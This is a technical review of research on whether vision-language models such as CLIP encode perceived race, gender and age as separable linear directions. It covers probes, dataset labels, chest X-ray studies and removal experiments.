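# How vision-language models represent race, gender and age, and whether these categories are separable directions

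## What a direction in a feature space is, and five meanings of "separable"

A vision-language model processes pictures and text together. It turns each picture and each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. These numbers act as coordinates, so each embedding is a point in a space called the model's feature space. Pictures with similar content tend to lie close together, so a program can search a photo library by subject instead of by file name.

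A simple classifier can often recover a person's perceived race, gender or age using only the embedding of their face. Much technical work treats each category as a direction in the feature space, along which one can measure or move a face's embedding. But the humanities scholars Fabian Offert and Thao Phan have claimed that race is "dissolved" in feature space. Whether these positions conflict depends on what "a separate direction" means, and studies use the idea for at least five different properties.

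### How CLIP learns from captions

Most of the evidence concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, and models with the same design. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pairs of pictures and text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. They did not filter the result further, and report that CLIP learned many social biases from it.

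CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for pictures (the image encoder) and one for text (the text encoder). Both produce lists of numbers with the same number of entries. The program rescales each list so that it has length 1 when drawn as an arrow from the origin. In training, the program takes a batch of 32,768 picture-caption pairs and compares every picture with every caption, which makes about a billion combinations. It then adjusts both networks so that the lists for the original pairs become more alike and the lists for mismatched pairs become less alike.

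Cosine similarity measures how close two arrows are in direction. Multiplying their two lists number by number and adding up the products gives the dot product, and dividing that by the product of the arrows' lengths gives the cosine similarity. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. CLIP's arrows all have length 1, so their cosine similarity equals their dot product.

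Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the contrastive loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For a batch of N pairs, with x for picture embeddings and y for text embeddings, it is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

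The first fraction is the probability the model gives the right caption for picture *i*, out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right picture for caption *i*. If both were 1 for every pair, the loss would be zero. The number *t*, which the model also learns, sets how strongly a difference in cosine affects these probabilities. Suppose a batch holds only two pairs, and a picture has a cosine of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the other. At CLIP's starting value of *t*, about 14.3, the right caption gets a probability of 0.81. At the permitted maximum of 100, it gets more than 0.9999. A picture and its caption therefore don't have to be very close together, as long as the other captions are a little further away.

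Zhai and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replaced this loss with a simpler one in their model SigLIP. The new loss treats each possible pairing of a picture and a caption as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the two belong together, so it doesn't need to compare a picture with the whole batch at once. Both models are contrastive encoders, and neither loss has a term for race, gender or age. The models can come to represent these categories only because they help match pictures with captions, or because they correlate with something else that does.

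Contrastive encoders are also used in generative vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and write an answer. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built 210 such systems from 70 picture encoders and three language models. They left each encoder unchanged, trained a layer connecting it to the language model, and then trained that layer and the language model together. In such a system, the encoder determines what visual information the language model receives. Findings about an encoder are therefore relevant to the generative models that use it, although later layers may change that information.

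### How a phrase becomes a classifier

Once pictures and text share a space, anyone can make a classifier by writing a few phrases. To sort pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, one embeds "A photo of a cat." and "A photo of a dog.", computes the cosine similarity between each picture and both phrases, and picks the phrase with the higher score. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task. The wording matters somewhat. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, Radford and colleagues raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points by using the "A photo of a" template instead of the bare label, and by another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates.

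CLIP has no fixed list of labels. It returns whichever of the supplied phrases best matches the image, even when the match is poor. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 10,000 photographs of faces, using labels that combined race and gender, plus terms for criminals and animals. CLIP assigned a criminal or animal term to 29.5% of the faces aged 10 to 19. Adding the label "child" reduced that share to 14.7%, with the same pictures and model.

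*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes a "modality gap" in CLIP, whose picture embeddings and text embeddings lie in separate cones of the shared space. Zero-shot classification still works because it only compares how well different phrases match the same picture. But a phrase's embedding does not resemble a typical embedding of a matching picture, and the direction that separates two phrases may not be the one that best separates the matching pictures.

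### Directions, scores and probes

A direction is an arrow in the feature space, written as a list of numbers the same length as an embedding. An embedding's score on a direction is the dot product of the two. A linear probe is a classifier that uses such a score. To train one, a researcher freezes the model, collects its embeddings of labelled pictures, and fits one weight for each number in the embedding, plus a cut-off. The weights form a direction. A probe for age, for example, classifies a picture as "old" when its score passes the cut-off.

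In an invented example, embeddings have only two numbers and are not rescaled to length 1. An old woman's embedding is (2, 4), so its score on the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4.

| Face | Embedding | Score on (0, 1) | Score on (0.6, 0.8) | Score on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young woman | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Old woman | (2, 4) | 4 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Young man | (5, 1) | 1 | 3.8 | 5 |
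| Old man | (7, 2) | 2 | 5.8 | 7 |

A probe with weights (0, 1) and a cut-off of 1.5 sorts all four faces correctly by age, and so does one with weights (0.6, 0.8) and a cut-off of 4.1. A successful probe therefore does not identify a unique direction for age, since others may do as well on the same pictures. The direction (1, 0) mostly orders the faces by gender, and it fails for age because it puts the young man above the old woman.

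### Five properties under one word

A category is *readable* if some classifier can recover it from the embedding, and linearly readable if a linear probe can. This is the weakest of the five properties. Age is linearly readable in the invented example, but this doesn't determine whether it has any of the other four properties.

A category is *nameable* if the direction derived from words for it also puts pictures in the right order. A researcher might subtract the text embedding of "a young person" from that of "an old person" and score faces along the difference. The usual measure of such an ordering is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect order and 0.5 is guessing. If the difference in the example were (1, 0), the old faces would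 score 2 and 7 and the young ones 1 and 5. Three of the four old-young pairs would be in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.75. Age would then be readable but poorly nameable, since the direction (0, 1) gives an AUROC of 1.

CLIP shows a similar gap. On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, phrases did 10 to 25 percentage points worse than probes trained on the same embeddings. For faces labelled White in FairFace, a large face collection, a probe got race right 93.4% of the time and phrases only 58.3%. For gender on the same faces, the figures were 96.5% and 95.9%. On the remaining faces, phrases got race right 91.3% of the time, against the probe's 92.8%. A badly placed cut-off could produce this lopsided pattern even if the faces were ranked well. Because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the cut-off, these figures don't establish that race is not nameable. Radford and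 colleagues also point out that the FairFace classifier they compare against divides race only into White and Non-White, so the comparison is a poor guide to finer labels.

*Additive* is a stronger property, requiring that a change of category move the embedding in the same way whatever else is in the picture. In the example, ageing moves the woman by (1, 3) and the man by (2, 1). These shifts are 45 degrees apart, so age is readable but not additive. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish three claims. Linear separability means that a linear probe can read the category. Directional linearity means that all the shifts point the same way but may differ in length. Additive linearity means that the shifts are identical in both direction and length. They stress that separability does not guarantee a consistent direction.

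They then tested directions in 46 picture encoders. Real collections rarely contain two pictures that differ in only one respect, so the researchers matched each embedding from one class to a near neighbour from the other, subtracted to get a shift, and measured how well each shift lined up with the average of the rest. Within one kind of picture, the shifts lined up better than chance in 99.1% of tests. That fell to 52.2%, over ten concepts, when the direction was estimated on one kind of picture and tested on another. The direction from young to old was among those that transferred best. It carried over between faces and hands in 94.6% of tests, presumably because wrinkles look much the same on both. Shifts can line up better than chance and still be far from identical, and race and gender were not among the ten concepts.

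Theory gives a reason to expect some additivity. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) considered a model whose linear classifiers learn from some combinations of concepts and must then work on all of them, with the same confidence whichever valid set of combinations they learned from. They proved that, with two-valued concepts and standard training, such a model's embeddings must be sums of one part per concept, and the directions of different concepts must be at right angles. They found this structure only in part in CLIP, SigLIP and the image-only model DINO, and models with more of it performed better on unfamiliar combinations.

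Right angles alone are weak evidence of separateness, though. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal when embeddings are long. In an embedding of 768 numbers, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04 in absolute value.

A category is *localised* if one neuron, or one feature that a sparse autoencoder has learned, represents it and little else. In the example, the second number comes close to doing this for age, since it is 1 for both young faces and higher for both old ones. Rotating the whole space by 45 degrees would spread age over both numbers, but it would preserve every distance and angle, and probes rotated the same way would still work. CLIP's loss depends only on dot products, so rotating the image and text embeddings together would not change it.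 The loss therefore does not favour embeddings in which a single number stands for something, and a category can be perfectly readable, even additive, without being localised in the final embedding.

Finally, a category is *removable* if one can take it out without harming other content and no classifier can then recover it. In the example, the average shift from young to old is (1.5, 2), which points along (0.6, 0.8). Deleting that direction leaves each face with a single position on the perpendicular line: −0.8 for the old woman, 0.2 for the young woman, 3.4 for the young man and 4.4 for the old man. Gender is still readable because the women are at one end and the men at the other. The old faces are now at the two ends and the young faces in the middle, so no single cut-off separates old from young, but a rule with two cut-offs recovers everyone's age. Age is therefore not removable by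 deleting this direction, even though it was readable along a line.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that "linear representation" covers several claims about different mathematical objects. A probe's weights and a shift between embeddings are both lists of numbers of the same length, but they behave differently when the units of the space change. If the second number of every embedding in the example doubles, the average shift grows from (1.5, 2) to (1.5, 4), while the probe (0, 1) must shrink to (0, 0.5) to keep giving the same scores. Good probe results alone are therefore not evidence that adding the probe's weights to an embedding will change the category.

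After reviewing the literature, Lee and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. One of their examples is gender, which one study defined as the step from "king" to "queen" and another as the bias in sentences about nurses. A result for one definition may not hold for the other, even though both are called "gender". For race, the problem of definition starts with the labels.

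### What the face labels record

Studies in this literature use at least four different things as race or as a proxy for it. Perceived race is the label that other people give a face. Self-identified race is the answer a person gives when asked. Ancestry is where a person's forebears lived, which researchers estimate from family records or DNA. Skin tone is how light or dark a person's skin is, or in practice how light or dark it looks in a photograph taken under particular lighting. A probe can learn only the kind of label attached to its training images.

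*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019), the most common dataset in these studies, records perceived race. Kärkkäinen and Joo collected 108,501 face images, mostly from Flickr, and aimed for balance among seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They started from the US Census Bureau's categories, split some of them, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few pictures. They treated Latino as a race that can be judged from the face, but noted that others often treat it as an ethnicity.

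Three crowd workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face in FairFace, and the researchers kept a label if two workers agreed. If all three differed, three more workers judged the face, and the researchers discarded it if those also disagreed. They then trained a classifier on the labels and rechecked by hand the faces on which it differed from the workers. This makes the labels consistent but removes some of the faces that people find hard to place, so a probe may do better on FairFace than on the faces in an ordinary crowd. Some of the seven race labels are also harder to recognize than others. On three outside datasets, Kärkkäinen and Joo's classifier was right on average for 92.8% of White faces but only 37.6% of Southeast Asian and 24.7% of Latino ones.

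Kärkkäinen and Joo rejected skin colour as a substitute because it changes with lighting, varies widely within each group, and is a single scale from light to dark, which did not help tell East Asian from White faces in their measurements. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), other researchers have since used a program to add a two-way skin-tone label to FairFace. Two studies of the same pictures may therefore be testing different things, one race and the other skin tone.

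FairFace also labels gender as the workers perceived it, with two values, male and female. It divides age into nine bands, from 0–2 to 70 and over, which researchers often regroup. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of how models picture health workers, uses three age groups and counts everyone aged 50 and over as old. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) uses five, and its oldest group starts at 60. An "old" direction fitted to one grouping is therefore not quite the same as one fitted to the other.

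The Chicago Face Database is a much smaller collection of studio portraits that psychologists made for experiments, and its volunteers reported their own race. The uniform lighting and pose remove many accidental differences between groups, but the pictures look little like those on the internet. CelebA, with about 200,000 pictures of celebrities, has labels for gender and age but none for race, and Agarwal and colleagues note that most of its faces are lighter-skinned. Studies can use it to examine gender directions, but they need labels from another source to examine race. None of the three collections records ancestry.

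### Measuring imbalance in search results

Some studies ask what a category does to search results, for instance whether the query "a photo of a doctor" returns mostly men. Their usual measure, Max Skew, comes from work at the networking site LinkedIn. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, define the skew of a group *a* among the first *k* results as

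$$\text{Skew}_a@k=\ln\left(\frac{\text{share of } a \text{ in the top } k}{\text{target share of } a}\right)$$

Max Skew is the largest of these values over all groups. It is 0 when every group has its target share and positive otherwise, because if one group falls short of its share, another must exceed its own. If 70% of the top results are men and the target is 50%, the skew is ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.34, for men and ln(0.3/0.5), or about −0.51, for women. Max Skew is then 0.34, which some papers multiply by 100 and report as 34.

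The formula uses the natural logarithm, but the worked example in the LinkedIn paper uses a base-10 value. In that example, men make up 20% of the results against a target of 40%, and the paper gives ln(0.5) as roughly −0.3, when it is actually −0.69. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) leaves out the logarithm and defines skew as the plain ratio, so a balanced result scores 1 instead of 0.

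The target can also be set in different ways: as an equal share for each group, the group's share of the available pictures, or a figure set by law. With equal targets, the highest possible Max Skew rises with the number of groups, from ln 2 (about 0.69) for two groups to ln 7 (about 1.95) for FairFace's seven race labels. A higher Max Skew for race than for gender may therefore be due only to the larger number of labels.

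## What classifiers can read from the embeddings

The number of labels also affects how accurate a probe appears. In 2021, Radford and colleagues trained a logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, on CLIP's embeddings of FairFace pictures. They compared it with CLIP using phrases, FairFace's own classifier, and a probe on an older model trained to predict hashtags on Instagram pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for faces labelled White and then for all other faces.

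| Classifier | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on CLIP | 93.4 / 92.8 | 96.5 / 97.7 | 63.8 / 63.1 |
| CLIP with phrases | 58.3 / 91.3 | 95.9 / 97.2 | 57.1 / 54.3 |
| FairFace's classifier | 93.7 / 75.4 | 94.2 / 94.4 | 59.7 / 60.7 |
| Probe on the Instagram model | 90.8 / 87.2 | 93.2 / 93.9 | 54.2 / 54.1 |

The race column appears to involve only two labels, White and Non-White, which may be why race looks almost as readable as gender in these figures. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) reports results for logistic regression on two smaller versions of CLIP, using all seven race labels. The next table compares these results, in percent, with the score from always guessing the largest group.

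| Category | Largest group | Probe on ViT-B/32 | Probe on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 2 labels | 53 | 95 | 96 |
| Race, 7 labels | 19 | 71 | 74 |
| Age, 9 bands | 30 | 60 | 62 |

Race accuracy is about 20 points lower than in 2021. The smaller models can't account for most of the drop, because gender and age accuracy stayed within about four points of the earlier figures. CLIP's large lead over FairFace's own classifier also mostly disappears. According to *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, that classifier gets 72% right on seven labels. Race accuracy means little without the list of labels, because merging East Asian and Southeast Asian into one label raises the FairFace classifier's score to 77.7%, and CLIP's score with phrases from 64.2% to 70.7%. With only four broad labels and a different set of faces, CLIP with phrases reached 92.6% in *VariFace*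 (2024).

The probe and FairFace's classifier reach similar scores, although the classifier is a network trained for these labels and the probe only applies weights to numbers that CLIP had already computed for another purpose. Many of the remaining errors may therefore come from the pictures and labels, not from information missing from CLIP's embeddings.

Age has the lowest accuracy, but a test with nine age bands is strict, since calling a 39-year-old 41 counts as an error. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that FairFace's classifier mostly confuses neighbouring age groups. If CLIP's probes err in the same way, 62% is too low a measure of how well the embeddings order people by age. Probe accuracy on age also varies less between studies than phrase accuracy. *Analyzing Character Representation in Media Content using Multimodal Foundation Model* (2025) reports 60.1% for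 a probe and 39.8% for phrases, which brings the range across all three studies to 60–64% for probes and 40–57% for phrases.

Classifiers can read gender at much the same rate across race labels. Radford and colleagues' probe was between 96.5% and 98.4% accurate in each of the seven groups. Age affects accuracy more than race does. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) tested CLIP models after further training on FairFace and found that gender accuracy varied widely across age groups, most noticeably for children under 10, presumably because small children's faces offer fewer cues.

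### Why seven labels need several directions

A probe for two labels has one direction. A probe for seven has a list of weights $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each label *k*, and turns an embedding *x* into probabilities with the formula

$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{w_k\cdot x+b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot x+b_j}}$$

The classifier scores White above Latino for a face with embedding $x$ when $(w_{\text{White}}-w_{\text{Latino}})\cdot x+b_{\text{White}}-b_{\text{Latino}}$ is positive, so the direction for this pair is the difference between the two weight vectors. Seven labels make 21 pairs, each with its own direction, so a single race direction makes sense only for a chosen pair of groups. All 21 directions can be built from six of them, such as the differences between White and each other label, so race as FairFace defines it can take up as many as six dimensions.

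### Chest X-rays as the hard case

Race labels for faces record what annotators saw, so it is unsurprising that a model can recover them. Models can also recover some information about race from chest X-rays, where people can hardly see it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, showed 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists with over ten years of experience. The radiologists could often tell the patient's sex but did barely better than guessing on race. A linear probe on CheXzero, a contrastive encoder for X-rays and radiology reports, identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78.

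Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, looked for race, sex and age in the embeddings of six such encoders, using 8,950 X-rays from a Boston hospital. They first plotted the images along the top two principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. The plots showed no clear grouping by race, sex or age. They then trained three classifiers: a linear probe, a neural network with one hidden layer, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the images closest to it. The classifiers' AUROCs for race were as follows.

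| Encoder | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| BioViL-T | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| CheXzero | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| MedCLIP | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The empty plots and the weak nearest-neighbour results are compatible with a good race direction. Suppose that embeddings have 500 numbers and that two equally large groups have averages that differ by 2 on one of them. Within a group, people vary on that number with a standard deviation of 1, and on each of the other 499 with a standard deviation of 2. A probe that uses only the one informative number has an AUROC of 0.92. Principal component analysis will mostly pick up the other numbers because they vary more. The average squared distance between two people is about 3,994 if they belong to the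 same group and 3,998 if they don't, so a person's nearest neighbours are almost as likely to come from the other group as from their own.

The linear probe's failure on BioViL is more serious because the small neural network did much better on the same embeddings. Such a network computes scores along many directions, applies a nonlinear function to each score, and combines the results, so it can learn rules that no single direction expresses. For example, if one group's embeddings lay at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups would have the same average, and every direction would give an AUROC of 0.5. Checking whether the two numbers have the same sign would still sort everyone correctly. Something like this could happen if a cue indicated one racial group in men and another in women. A classifier could then read race from the embeddings even though there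 was no race direction along which to score or move an image.

Other studies cast doubt on whether this is usual. Sourget and colleagues' linear probe on CheXzero had an AUROC of 0.75 for sex, and their neural network had 0.93. But Yang and colleagues reached 0.92 for female patients with a linear probe on the same model. They used embeddings from the second-to-last layer and a balanced set of images, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, some of the gap between linear and nonlinear classifiers may come from how the researchers set up the linear ones.

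Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, compared a linear probe with a neural network on X-rays of 15,000 patients from Stanford. For race, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.70 and the network 0.68 on BiomedCLIP, a contrastive encoder trained on biomedical images and text. Both scored 0.80 on RAD-DINO, an image-only model for radiology. The linear probe therefore recovered race about as well as the network did. But none of these later studies tested BioViL, so its result may well reflect a real difference between encoders.

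A linear classifier can read race from a model's embeddings even if the model was trained without captions or medical data. In a separate set of probes, Askari and Golnari measured an AUROC of 0.76 for DINOv2, which learned from ordinary pictures without text, and 0.68 for BiomedCLIP. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 182,084 X-rays of patients recorded as Black or White to probe six encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, whose training was unrelated to X-rays. The linear probes had AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.90.

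### Whether the boundary lies in the embedding or the reader

A generative VLM does not need a separate probe because its language model names a category from the picture. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) compares two such systems, LaViDa-Dream and LaViDa-LLaDA, which have the same vision encoder and training pipeline but different language models. Both generate an answer by filling in masked text over several steps.

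The researchers gave each system 1,988 FairFace pictures, balanced by race and gender, and asked it to choose among the seven race labels. With pictures cropped tightly around the face, the two systems had almost the same overall accuracy, 41.0% and 40.5%, but made quite different errors. LaViDa-Dream labelled 63% of Latino faces and 84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. LaViDa-LLaDA mostly labelled faces from both groups as Indian or White. It also got 64% of Indian faces right, against 25% for LaViDa-Dream. Every answer was one of the seven labels, so unreadable output can't account for the errors. Ambiguous labels can't fully account for them either, because both systems got the same pictures and labels but erred in different directions.

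Atabuzzaman and Thomas conclude that the language model influences which racial categories dominate, but this is uncertain for two reasons. They describe LaViDa's training as joint fine-tuning, which may have changed the vision encoder differently in the two systems. The question also listed East Asian as option A, and they report no test with the race labels in another order. A bias toward the first option could explain some of LaViDa-Dream's errors, though not all of its behaviour, since it labelled 86% of Black faces correctly. A more decisive test would train the same kind of probe on each system's embeddings of the same faces. If the probes made the same errors, the difference between the systems would have to arise after the encoder.

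Even with a fixed encoder, the boundary between two categories depends on the classifier that reads the embeddings. If a probe gives a face a score of 2.0 for Latino and 1.9 for White, raising the offset for White by 0.2 changes the answer without changing the embedding. The embedding still determines which faces are close together and which groups a simple rule can tell apart. Groups that overlap in the embedding will be the most sensitive to the choice of classifier, which would explain why Latino and Southeast Asian faces move between labels so easily. FairFace's classifier, a separate network with its own embedding, shows a different pattern and often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian in *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026).

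Whether vision or language layers affect gender bias more can also depend on the prompt. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the activity of individual layers and measured the effect on gender bias. In LLaVA-1.5, replacing vision layers had little effect. In the newer LLaVA-NeXT, it had about as much effect as replacing early language layers. In a system that condenses the image through a module called a Q-Former, language layers had more effect when the prompt included an occupation, and vision layers did when it did not.

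### Chance, memorisation and the choice of probe

A probe's score should be compared with the score it would get if the embeddings held no information. Plain accuracy can mislead when groups differ in size. If 81% of faces are Non-White, a probe that always answers "Non-White" is 81% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each group, so the same probe scores 50%.

*TEMPER* (2026), a study of embeddings from face-recognition systems, uses this measure for gender and for four ethnicity labels. Chance is 50% for gender and 25% for ethnicity, and the study estimates that luck could raise an ethnicity score to at most 25.4% to 25.7%. On the original embeddings, nearest neighbours scored highest for gender and a neural network scored highest for ethnicity. In the chest X-rays, nearest neighbours had been the weakest method for race. Researchers who try only one kind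 of classifier may therefore miss information that another would find. A score above chance shows that the information is present, but one classifier scoring at chance does not rule it out.

A powerful classifier can also succeed by memorising individual people. A control task tests for this by giving each person in the dataset a random label and training the same classifier on those labels. If it does well on other pictures of the same people, it must have learned to recognise individuals, because the labels have no other pattern. The gap between its scores on the real and random labels indicates how much it learned about the category. Sourget and colleagues guarded against memorisation more directly by keeping all images of a patient in the same part of the data, so their classifiers could not score well on test images by recognising patients from training.

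### Readable information may go unused

A probe's success at predicting a category from the embeddings doesn't show that the model, or another classifier built on the same embeddings, relies on that category. The usual test is to remove the category from the embeddings and see what changes.

Kim and colleagues tested whether linear classifiers for ten X-ray findings, such as pneumonia, depended on 24 patient attributes. For each attribute, they fitted a linear regression that predicted the embeddings from the attribute, subtracted the prediction, and retrained the classifiers. If the AUROC fell, the classifiers had depended on what was subtracted. Sex could be predicted from the embeddings with an average AUROC of 0.94, but subtracting it lowered the AUROC for the findings by less than 0.001. Race could be predicted with an AUROC of 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the AUROC for the findings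 by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict than either, at 0.77, but subtracting it lowered the AUROC for the findings by 0.018, twelve times as much as subtracting race.

Linear subtraction leaves nonlinear traces, and a neural network could still recover race afterwards. The researchers repeated the test on five attributes with a nonlinear removal method, and removed random directions as a control. Removing sex and race again had the least effect. The classifiers' AUROC still differed between race groups, by 0.069 on average. The small effect of removing race suggests that this gap has other causes, and Kim and colleagues link it to differences in how common the findings are in each group.

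Results for age were less consistent. Classifiers on BiomedCLIP wrongly called patients under 40 healthy more often than the largest age group, by 16.7 percentage points. When Askari and Golnari removed linear information about age, sex and race together, the gap fell to 5.4 points. Kim and colleagues removed age along with two heart conditions, but the age gap in AUROC did not narrow. The results may differ because the studies used different measures. AUROC depends only on how patients within a group rank against each other, while the rate of missed illness also depends on where the cut-off falls. Information about age could shift a whole group's scores past the cut-off without changing their order.

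Text-only language models show a similar gap between the information a probe can read and the information the model uses. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, trained linear probes that identified the ethnic group mentioned in a text about 75% of the time. They then located neurons aligned with the probes' directions and reversed those neurons' effect. Some biased predictions changed, but much of the bias remained. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) also distinguishes between what is readable in a language model and what is used. It warns against applying findings about political or economic attributes to race, for which the model's internal structure was weaker and changed when the researchers reworded the prompt. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) disabled parts of CLIP's image encoder and found clearer effects for gender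 bias than for age bias.

### The cue may lie outside the face

A probe for gender could respond to facial features, hair, make-up, clothes or the setting. Cropping the picture can help narrow this down. In *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026), which used 11,299 smartphone pictures, accuracy for gender was 95.9% on whole faces and 86.2% on only the region around the eyes. Much of the information is therefore in a small part of the face, although that region still includes eyebrows and any eye make-up.

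Atabuzzaman and Thomas compared tight crops with looser ones that included more of the surroundings. LaViDa-LLaDA's race accuracy rose from 40.5% to 50.7% with the looser crops. MMaDA, another diffusion model, recognised 69% of women in tight crops and 94% in loose ones. In LLaVA-1.5, which writes its answers word by word, accuracy rose from 24% to 52% for Latino faces but fell from 80% to 62% for White ones. The surroundings therefore changed which labels the model tended to choose, rather than simply making it more accurate. A looser crop adds hair, clothes and background all at once, so separating their effects requires pictures that differ in only one of them.

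The examples used to train a probe also influence which cue it learns. Hu and colleagues trained probes on clinical notes that either stated a patient's race or implied it through language or country of origin, then looked up the words closest to each probe's direction. For Black patients, probes trained on stated race were closest to words such as "African" and "black", while those trained on implied race were closest to "Haiti" and "Caribbean". For White patients, probes trained on implied race were closest to "Russia" and "Moscow".

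### The label may be wrong

A probe's score measures agreement with the labels. If annotators misjudged a face, a probe that repeats their mistake is scored as correct. Scores on FairFace, which labels perceived race, are also not interchangeable with scores on the Stanford X-rays, where patients reported their own race and Hispanic patients are distributed among the other groups.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tested FairFace's classifier, which was trained on perceived race, on the Chicago Face Database, where people reported their own. The classifier was right about 90% of the time with four race labels and 97% of the time for gender. For those four broad racial groups, perceived and self-reported race mostly agree, at least in uniform studio portraits.

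## Axes defined by words

Anyone can define an axis with just two phrases, whereas a linear probe needs many labelled pictures. This makes it possible to build an axis for almost any concept, including those with few labelled pictures, such as "patriotic" or "politically engaged". But the axis may not order pictures by what the words mean. If it does, the category is nameable.

For age, the axis is the embedding of "a photo of an old person" minus that of "a photo of a young person". The score of a picture with embedding *x* is then

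$$x\cdot(t_{\text{old}}-t_{\text{young}})=x\cdot t_{\text{old}}-x\cdot t_{\text{young}}$$

CLIP's embeddings have length 1, so the right-hand side is a difference between two cosine similarities. Scoring pictures on this axis and splitting them at zero is therefore the same as zero-shot classification with two labels. If a picture has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with the "old" phrase and 0.24 with the "young" one, it scores 0.03. When CLIP's multiplier *t* is at its maximum of 100, this small difference gives the "old" phrase a probability of 0.95.

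The method comes from older language models that gave every word one fixed embedding. In those models, the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". CLIP's text encoder embeds whole phrases, so the step from "young" to "old" could differ between women, men and soldiers.

### When the step between phrases is constant

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, worked out when such a step stays the same. They call a set of phrase embeddings decomposable if each one is a sum with one vector for each part of the phrase, for example

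$$u_{\text{old woman}}=u_0+u_{\text{old}}+u_{\text{woman}}$$

where $u_0$ is the average of all the phrases in the set. They proved that embeddings have this form exactly when the difference between two phrases depends only on the parts that differ. "Old woman" minus "young woman" must equal "old man" minus "young man". This is additivity, applied to text instead of pictures. It is a demanding property. Seven race words, two gender words and nine age words make 126 phrases, but if their embeddings are additive, they span at most 1 + 6 + 1 + 8 = 16 dimensions.

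The condition also has a meaning in terms of probabilities. Trager and colleagues treat the dot product of a phrase and a picture as the logarithm of the probability that the two occur together, up to a constant. A picture's score on the step from "young woman" to "old woman" is then the log of the ratio between the probabilities of those two phrases. If the picture embeddings span the whole space, the steps for women and men are equal exactly when, for every picture *y*,

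$$\log\frac{p(\text{old woman}\mid y)}{p(\text{young woman}\mid y)}=\log\frac{p(\text{old man}\mid y)}{p(\text{young man}\mid y)}$$

Age and gender must be independent given the picture, though they can be correlated in the world. Women can outnumber men among the old people in the training pictures without violating this condition, because a clear photograph usually shows each person's age and gender separately. A blurred picture that could show an old man or a young woman, but not an old woman or a young man, does violate it, because learning the person's gender would then reveal their age.

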